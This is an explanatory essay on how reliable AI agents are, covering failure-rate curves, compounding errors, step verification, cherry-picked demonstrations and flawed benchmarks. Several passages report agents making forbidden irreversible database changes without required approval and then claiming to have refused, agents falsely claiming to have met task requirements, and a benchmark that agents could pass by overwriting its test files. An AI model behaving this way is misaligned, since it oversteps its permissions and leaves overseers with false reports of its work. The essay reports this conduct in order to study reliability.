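The three curves are constructed to agree at five hours, and they stay fairly close for some distance on either side, where most of the useful data are. Ord says METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but still leans slightly toward the Weibull as the more plausible account of how failure works. In the fits Ord compares, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and Ord calls horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

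Few long tasks are available to test the curves on. METR's set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. The longest take about 30 hours, so every figure in the 40-hour row of the table is an extrapolation.

Short tasks make it hard to tell the Weibull curve from a constant hazard rate, because both predict few failures. On a 16-second task, the Weibull curve predicts that the agent fails 1% of the time, and a constant hazard rate predicts 0.06%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take about 300 independent attempts with no failures, and one task with a faulty scoring program could spoil the result. Repeating the same few tasks wouldn't be enough, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. They would have expected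 about 60% if the runs had been independent.

A developer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't work out from an agent's 50% horizon how long its tasks can be. The only dependable way to find out is to test the agent many times on tasks like the ones it will do.

### Do agents get safer as they go, or are some tasks just easier?

Hamilton's result suggests that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and the same shape can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

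Suppose an agent faces a constant hazard rate within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 93% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 72%. If the hazard rate were the same for all tasks, the success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 72% raised to the eighth power, or 7%. The actual rate is 29%, because the agent still completes 57% of the easy tasks. The average success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

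Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even a rising one. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard rate, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than most of the values Hamilton found for real agents.

Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, and the amount of agreement shows how much of the curve's shape comes from the mixture of difficulties. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no good evidence that hazard rates fall within a task. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's original data set and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer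 one. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set that METR had timed with people, the results suggested a rising rate for none of the ten, so it is too early to conclude that hazard rates rise.

Zhao's method also requires the start of a long task to be as hard as a short task of the same length. To test this, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model had to multiply its latest result by the next number on one list and add the next number on the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version, and the model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

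The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when those steps were the whole task, and in 72% when they were the first half of a longer one. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap was more than 31 percentage points when Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists, though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. But the results show that an agent's error rate can depend on how much work remains, which can't be seen in a plot of success against task length.

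### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes can also raise its error rate. The early self-directed agents saved false results and built later tasks on them, but they were reasoning correctly from bad information. Sinha and colleagues found that models became worse at a task after seeing that they had done it badly.

In one experiment, each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

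A constant error rate could not explain this, because accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, the team rewrote the models' history. With a history of correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer input. As they put more wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models lost much less accuracy on long inputs, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history of mistakes may make further mistakes more likely.

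Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. One possible reason is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the answer right over continuing the text. Another is that the models can't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers only partly worked.

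Reasoning also let models do much more in one go. The team searched for the largest number of additions that each model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models are from 2025, and the leading ones have improved since. But reasoning probably doesn't prevent every problem caused by a task's length, because Qwen3-8B also reasoned before answering in Zhao's test and still did worse on the longer version.

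Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes also led to later ones in more realistic tests of agents, including simulated online shopping. They describe success on their adding task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since a real agent has many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Their scoring also gives no credit to a model that notices and corrects a mistake, though doing so often decides whether a real agent succeeds.

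### What checking each step can do

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that checks a step before the agent uses the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Without a verifier, its chance of getting all of 50 steps right is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Now add a verifier that catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work. When it catches an error, the agent tries the step once more, and the scaffold accepts the second result without another check. A step ends correctly if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the verifier catches it and the second attempt is right:

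0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.99275

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.99275^50, or about 70%. The agent needs 50 checks and, on average, only two or three extra attempts.

The improvement depends heavily on the quality of the verifier, and on whether the second attempt is really a fresh chance:

| Arrangement | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| No checks | 8% |
| Verifier catches 90% of errors, one retry | 70% |
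| Same verifier, unlimited retries with a check each time | 77% |
| Same verifier, but it also rejects 5% of correct work | 62% |
| Verifier catches only 50% of errors | 26% |
| Verifier catches 90%, but retries succeed only half the time | 25% |

Unlimited retries add little, because most of the remaining failures are errors that the verifier missed. The last row probably describes the most realistic problem. An agent that fails a step because the instructions are ambiguous, or because it misunderstands how a tool works, is likely to fail the same way again. A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent may share the misunderstanding, much as Claudius and its manager both accepted the illegal onion contract.

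Checking only at the end is much less efficient than checking along the way. With a perfect test of only the finished work, the agent without step checks would need an average of 13 complete runs, or 650 steps, to produce one correct result. With the step checks in the original example, it would need about 75 steps. Early checks save work because they stop an agent from building 40 more steps on a mistake.

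### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took checking to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model writing out the whole solution usually fails beyond five or six disks.

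The team gave every move to a fresh agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. It saw none of the earlier history, so it could not lose track of that history or copy mistakes from it.

Instead of a verifier, the system used voting. It asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes, d, ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability:

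1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

The base model, GPT-4.1 mini, made roughly one error in 1,000 moves when its answers were short. At that rate, a single pass through the puzzle would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of success to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The team chose three, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so far longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

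This worked only because the steps were small. If each agent had to make many moves, two agents would rarely produce exactly the same sequence, and the computation needed to reach agreement would rise exponentially with the number of moves. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could complete in one turn. The amount of work covered by each vote may explain much of the difference between the two results.

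Voting also fails if the agents all make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model kept generating text after its reasoning had gone wrong.

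The result depends on knowing in advance how to divide the task. The researchers defined what counted as a step, supplied the strategy and chose a puzzle whose whole state fits in a few lines. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve it, and they leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. Claudius's shop had no fixed list of moves, and no short description could capture everything that mattered about it. Two good replies to a customer would rarely match word for word, so voting would require another way to tell whether they agreed.

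### Whether to split a long task among fresh agents

Some people have drawn the opposite lesson from Hamilton's analysis. If an agent's hourly risk of failure falls the longer it survives, replacing it with a fresh agent returns that risk to its highest level. The agent with a five-hour horizon and k at 0.6 completes a 40-hour task 9% of the time. Eight fresh agents, each doing five hours of the work, would all succeed only 0.5^8, or 0.4%, of the time. Splitting the task appears to make success about 23 times less likely.

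The calculation is correct, but it applies only if the hazard rate falls within each task, which METR's curve can't establish. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, splitting makes no difference. If an eight-hour task is easy, each of its one-hour pieces is easy too, and eight agents complete them all 57% of the time, the same rate as one agent. The apparent penalty comes from treating each piece as a new draw from the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

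The calculation also leaves out checking, which is the main reason to split a task. Suppose the hazard rate really does fall, and a verifier catches 90% of failures and never rejects correct work. The agents repeat any rejected work until the verifier accepts it, and each attempt is independent:

| | One agent, checked at the end | Eight agents, checked after each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the accepted result is correct | 50% | 47% |
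| Average amount of work, in human hours | 222 | 73 |

Splitting gives almost the same reliability for about a third of the work, even under the assumption that is least favorable to it.

In Zhao's experiment, when Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate returned to about the level of a 24-step task. The fresh start both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped. The fresh start also depended on someone supplying the correct halfway value, since an agent that inherits a wrong value will fail however carefully it works.

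A fresh agent also starts without what the previous one learned. This doesn't matter in the Towers of Hanoi, where the position of the disks contains all the relevant information. It could matter a lot in a large software project, where an agent may spend hours finding out how the parts fit together and can't easily put all of it into a handover note. Splitting works best where a piece of work ends in a short result that can be checked. After the insurance agent's coverage lookup, for example, the next agent needs only the patient's policy details, which a person can compare with the insurer's records.

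## How building for demonstrations affected accuracy and reliability

An agent that usually fails a long task will sometimes complete it, and a video of the successful run doesn't show the failed ones. In 2023 and 2024, many people first judged agents by videos, screenshots and benchmark scores that the agents' developers had chosen to publish. This made some agents look much more dependable than they were, although benchmark errors could understate an agent's performance as well as overstate it.

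### One good run or eight

Researchers use two measures to separate occasional success from dependable success. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
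|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

A developer recording a demonstration needs one good run, and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time will almost certainly produce one in eight tries. An airline that uses the same agent to handle eight customers' refunds needs all eight to go well, which will happen about one time in 60.

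A video that a developer picks from several attempts is weak evidence of an agent's reliability. Suppose a buyer thinks that an agent succeeds either 20% or 90% of the time. If the developer makes eight attempts and publishes the best, the weak agent will produce at least one success 83% of the time, and the strong agent almost always will. The strong agent is only 1.2 times as likely to yield a successful video, so the video should hardly change the buyer's mind. A success in a single live attempt would be stronger evidence, because the strong agent is 4.5 times as likely to achieve it. Eight successes in a row would leave almost no doubt that the agent is the strong one. The developer can also choose the task, which makes the video even weaker evidence.

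In practice, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and then average over tasks. With six successes in ten runs, for example, pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. An agent's average score can't replace this calculation, because agents with the same average can have very different patterns of success:

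| How an agent averages 60% | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% chance on half the tasks, 30% on the rest | 97% | 22% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 60% |

Pass@k is the right measure when a program can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, because a user can let the agent try eight times and keep a good result. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, needs only one correct proof. But an agent that emails customers or issues refunds affects somebody on every attempt, so the failed attempts matter too.

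A single run can miss rare mistakes even if nobody picked it for its result. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine models repeat 20 simulated office tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each. A program compared the database before and after every run and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. No combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among 13 combinations that sometimes did, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. That is a small sample, and a second sample of only five combinations gave 57.5%.

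Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the experiment, caused damage on only one task. On that task, it made a change without the required review board approval in 5 of 32 runs. A single trial would miss this problem 84% of the time, and eight trials would still miss it about a quarter of the time. Khurdi also found that one family of models sometimes made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so anyone who watched only the conversation would have counted those runs as safe.

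### AutoGPT's reception

AutoGPT, whose loop let a model choose its own commands, became popular before anyone had measured how often it worked. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reports that it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on April 21, 2023, about three weeks after its release. That was more than Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their servers. But a star is a bookmark, which people can add without running the program. The same article says it was unclear how useful such agents were for real tasks. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, also published by Sequoia, Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked" and thought agents were better at planning than at acting reliably. These doubts are more convincing because Sequoia is a venture capital firm, with good reason to be enthusiastic about new kinds of software.

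One of the best-known demonstrations was ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that a user told to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets disparaging people. None of this brought it closer to its goals, but it was entertaining to watch the agent write plans, search the web and post in public. Because nobody expected it to achieve its goals, viewers also had no way to notice that it was failing.

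Reviewers who wanted ordinary results were less impressed. In April 2023, Avram Piltch wrote in Tom's Hardware that AutoGPT "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it did not ask what the user wanted or let the user correct its course. Piltch still saw plenty of potential in such programs. Wired's failed search for an email address was a simpler test, with an answer the reporter could check. A handful of trials or videos can't establish how often the program succeeded. But the reviewers had less reason than the program's fans to hide a bad run, and the faults they described match the ones that users traced to its loop.

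AutoGPT's parent company, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in October 2023. The sum is poor evidence that investors believed the demonstrations, because they may have been paying as much for the team and its audience as for the program. Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* observes that projects like AutoGPT lost popularity as quickly as they had gained it, when they fell short of the hype.

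The company later built a different product under the same name. On the AutoGPT Platform, a user assembles a workflow by connecting blocks, each of which performs one action. The original self-directed program survives as AutoGPT Classic. The redesign moved much of the choice of steps from the model to the user, possibly because self-direction had proved too unreliable to sell. The company could also have had commercial reasons, since businesses often want software that fits their existing processes.

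### Devin

Cognition, an American start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Its videos showed Devin fixing bugs, training a model and working on a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin had solved 79 (13.9%) of the 570 problems it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The previous best for a system that had to find the relevant files by itself was about 2%.

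This was a large advance, though the agent still failed about six times in seven. Cognition published Devin's success rate, but a viewer who saw only the videos and the job title would probably have expected a much higher one. The benchmark run alone produced 79 successes, easily enough for a developer to fill a set of videos with good runs from an agent that usually fails. This result doesn't show how Cognition chose the runs it filmed.

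In January 2025, three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI described a month of using Devin for their own work. Of 20 tasks, it failed 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. One success was moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. In one failure, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support. The researchers could not predict which tasks would work, and Devin failed at some that resembled its early successes.

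Three successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 38%. The researchers also chose tasks that interested them rather than a random sample of software work. Still, a tool that could replace an engineer would be very unlikely to do this badly. The result was also close to Devin's launch score, although the tasks were different and Cognition had updated the product in between.

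Devin has since improved, and Cognition has become more specific about what Devin is for. In November 2025, the company reported that customers were merging 67% of Devin's proposed code changes into their projects, up from 34% a year earlier. It recommended Devin for tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, which is work for a bounded-task agent. The merge rate is an imperfect measure of success because customers learn which tasks to give Devin and may correct its code before accepting it.

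### Retries and shortcuts in benchmark scores

A benchmark should be harder than a video to use as a showcase, because the developer has to report the result for every task. But the developer still decides how many attempts the agent gets at each task, how much money it can spend, and how closely its design fits the test.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three agents with some of the highest scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, had elaborate methods for debugging code, exploring alternatives or reflecting on mistakes, and all three could run example tests before giving a final answer. For comparison, the team wrote a much simpler program that called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, stopping once the code passed the example tests.

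The simple program's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best elaborate agent's, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much to run as the simple program. Many researchers had credited planning and reflection for these agents' scores, but Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had tested whether retrying would do as well. They left open whether reflection might help with harder problems. With enough retries, a developer can raise a score without improving the agent's judgment. Kapoor and colleagues cited AlphaCode, an older system whose accuracy rose from almost zero on the first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

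The published scores were hard to reproduce. Many were higher than the best of the team's five runs, while some scores for the simpler comparison systems were lower than the worst of five. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but differences in setup could also explain it, and few developers repeat an evaluation that can cost thousands of dollars. The team also found that the developers of two agents had mistakenly counted some incorrectly completed tasks as correct.

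Benchmarks also allowed agents to take shortcuts. The usual protection is a held-out set of tasks that developers can't see while building their agents. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks the team reviewed had a suitable held-out set or a plan to add one. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of six websites, had no held-out set. Its leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the test. For example, to find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This procedure would stop working if the site changed the format of its addresses.

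Such procedures are good engineering for a bounded-task agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the procedures made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to automate tasks they already knew about. The score is misleading only if people read it as a measure of how well an agent can handle the web in general.

### Web agents on a harder test

By early 2025, developers of several web agents were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the test was too easy. It covered only 15 websites, and a language model had written many of its tasks. To check, they built a deliberately crude agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

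WebVoyager's automatic grading was generous. It used a language model to judge material that included the agent's own final answer. Agents sometimes falsely claimed in that answer to have met a requirement, and the judge often accepted the claim.

The team then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Six agents attempted every task. At least two people labeled each run as a success or failure, and a third settled disagreements.

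| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Operator and Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, but on a newer test, Online-Mind2Web, Operator did about twice as well as Browser Use. Three later agents did only about as well as SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, so their higher scores on WebVoyager did not reflect real progress. The two best agents, Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, did improve on SeeAct. On tasks that a person could finish in five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90% of the time and Operator 83%, but both did much worse on longer tasks.

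The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the earlier claims. Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google, to test how well they could navigate a website, but a real user wouldn't mind if an agent found the answer that way. In other ways the new test was easier than real use, because the team removed ambiguous tasks and websites that block automated visitors.

Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed results on the same tasks for SeeAct and Browser Use with newer models. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171 for the whole test. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, about nine times as much, which readers would not learn from accuracy scores alone. Agents have become much better at using computers since these tests, so the figures show how far claims and performance diverged in 2025 rather than what agents can do now.

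### Passing a test by doing nothing

Some benchmarks gave credit for work that an agent hadn't done. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability that the test was meant to measure, or could fail despite having it. In seven, the grading could mark a wrong result as right, or a right one as wrong. The team then ran experiments to find out how much some of these flaws mattered:

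| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as refusing an impossible request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
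| WebArena | Grading accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites have changed since the test was written | One agent's score 28 points too low |

τ-bench tests customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records but must follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the expected result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns an empty reply leaves the database unchanged and passes, without looking up a booking or reading a rule. It outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which resolved 35% of the airline tasks.

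Measuring consistency would not have exposed this flaw. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks on every attempt, so its pass^8 is also 38%, while an agent with a 60% chance of passing each task has a pass^8 of 1.7%. Repeated runs show whether an agent gets the same result each time, but a person still has to check that the test counts the right results.

### Wrong answers in the airline tasks

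The same airline tasks also had errors that lowered the scores of good agents. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the expected result of each task against the airline's policy. They found enough mistakes to limit any agent to a score of about 70%. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows compensation only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do. The answer key still required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

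Other tasks left out information. In 31 of the 50, the simulated customer's instructions were too vague to lead to a single right answer. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the test accepted only one of them. The team corrected the answer keys, added detail to the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
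|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks and three runs of each, the small differences between the original scores could easily be chance, but the differences between the corrected scores are harder to dismiss. A company that used the original test to choose a model could have picked the wrong one.

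Part of the increase came from making the tasks clearer. When a customer doesn't say which card to use, a good agent would ask. But in the original test, the simulated customer might not have been told which card to use, so asking wouldn't necessarily have helped. The corrected scores better measure whether an agent can follow a policy, but they probably overstate how well it would handle real customers, who are often vague.

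Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks reports known problems in 24 of the 50, and the highest accuracy it lists is 58.8%. On a cleaned version with only the other 26 tasks, the highest accuracy Princeton lists is 83.1%. According to *tau bench explained*, a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, τ-bench's maintainers have also made more than 75 task fixes in the 2026 version and added a warning to the original code that its tasks are out of date. Older τ-bench scores cited as evidence that agents are unreliable may therefore partly reflect errors in the test.

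### Whether demonstrations held back work on reliability

Some demonstrations and scores overstated what agents could do. This is well documented, and Answer.AI's trial and the web agents' results on a harder test are good evidence of it. Some critics also argue that the attention paid to demonstrations delayed work on making agents dependable, but this is an inference with much weaker evidence.

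The best support for the view that building for demonstrations hurt reliability comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that a narrow focus on accuracy led researchers to build needlessly complex and costly agents and to draw mistaken conclusions about why they worked. That effort could have gone into reliability. Developers also have less incentive to improve reliability if they can raise money with one good run. Spending another month to raise the success rate from 90% to 99% would barely change a demonstration video, though it would more than double the chance of eight good runs in a row.

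However, nobody knows what these developers would have done if they had not been building for demonstrations. The models of 2023 may have been too weak for dependable open-ended agents, whatever developers prioritized. The redesigns of ChatDev, which kept the same model, suggest that better engineering could help but would not have been enough. Demand for reliability also appeared fairly soon. τ-bench, which introduced the reliability metric pass^k, came out in 2024, a little over a year after AutoGPT.

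Public prototypes also helped expose agents' faults. Because AutoGPT was free and open, thousands of people could run it, and within weeks they had reported its repetition, poor memory and running costs. A company testing the same program privately might have found these faults too, but would have had little reason to publish them. Later improvements in agents' memory and testing address failures that became widely known through AutoGPT. According to Sequoia Capital, more realistic agents began to gain users in customer support and programming in 2024.

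AutoGPT's influence on this later work is harder to judge. Sequoia Capital credits LangChain with popularizing agents before AutoGPT appeared, so AutoGPT may have contributed more attention than new ideas. But the attention brought programmers and money, and some of both probably went into fixing the problems the first users had found.

Because τ-bench's tasks and grading code were public, Zhu and colleagues could show that an agent passed by doing nothing, and Cuadron and colleagues could correct the airline tasks. Outsiders can't audit a company's demonstration video in this way unless the company also publishes the failed attempts.

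## How reliable current agents are

Agents complete far more tasks than they did in 2024, but their reliability has improved much less. The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on both customer service tasks with fixed rules and open-ended assistant tasks, so the results also give some evidence of whether agents are more reliable on narrow work.

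### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and found the same four concerns in each. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. The team measures these with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

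| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and computation vary between runs |
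| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives changes to data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives a rewording of the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
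| Predictability | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. With three successes in five, it scores only 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so one that fails every task still counts as perfectly consistent. Of the two insurance agents that each get 90% of requests right, the one that always fails on the same 10% scores 1, while the one whose failures vary from run to run scores about 0.64.

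This means that an agent can become less consistent by getting better. If the old model never solved a task and the new model solves it in two runs out of five, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

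The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone who reviews an agent's work. Suppose an agent gets 80% of insurance requests right and reports 80% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use its confidence to find the mistakes. A second agent reports 90% confidence in every request it gets right and 60% in every one it gets wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but the nurse can find all its mistakes by checking the requests with confidence below 70%.

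Rabanser and colleagues' overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but excludes safety. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1 of every 100 tasks would therefore get a seemingly excellent score of 0.99, but those violations could be disastrous for an airline or a hospital.

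### What changed over two years of new models

The customer service tasks were the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. The open-ended tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set its temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

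The team then tested the agents under harder conditions. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, and the scaffold introduced tool, login and connection faults with a probability of 20%. In other runs, the team changed field names and data formats. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even for the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structure may make consistent behavior easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to fail. They add that benchmark difficulty or the testing method may also have contributed. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the benchmarks differ in far more than how open-ended their tasks are.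 A better test would give an agent the same job each time and vary only how much it had to decide for itself.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Across runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, and the amount of computation they used varied a great deal, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models' runs differ more because those models have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also explain part of the difference, since a small model gets a perfect consistency score on any task it always fails.

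A company with a narrow task that a small model already does well therefore shouldn't assume that a larger model would do it more consistently. It might have other reasons to switch, because calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. Models that reason before answering were more reliable than those that don't, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped surprisingly well with failed tools and renamed fields. But many were still sensitive to how the user phrased the same request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newest models were modestly less sensitive to phrasing.

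Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones. For anyone who plans to have people check an agent's doubtful cases, this is probably the most important difference between the two benchmarks. An agent's confidence has become a better guide to which cases those are on τ-bench's airline tasks, but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where a reviewer would have to check nearly everything or accept some errors.

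Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

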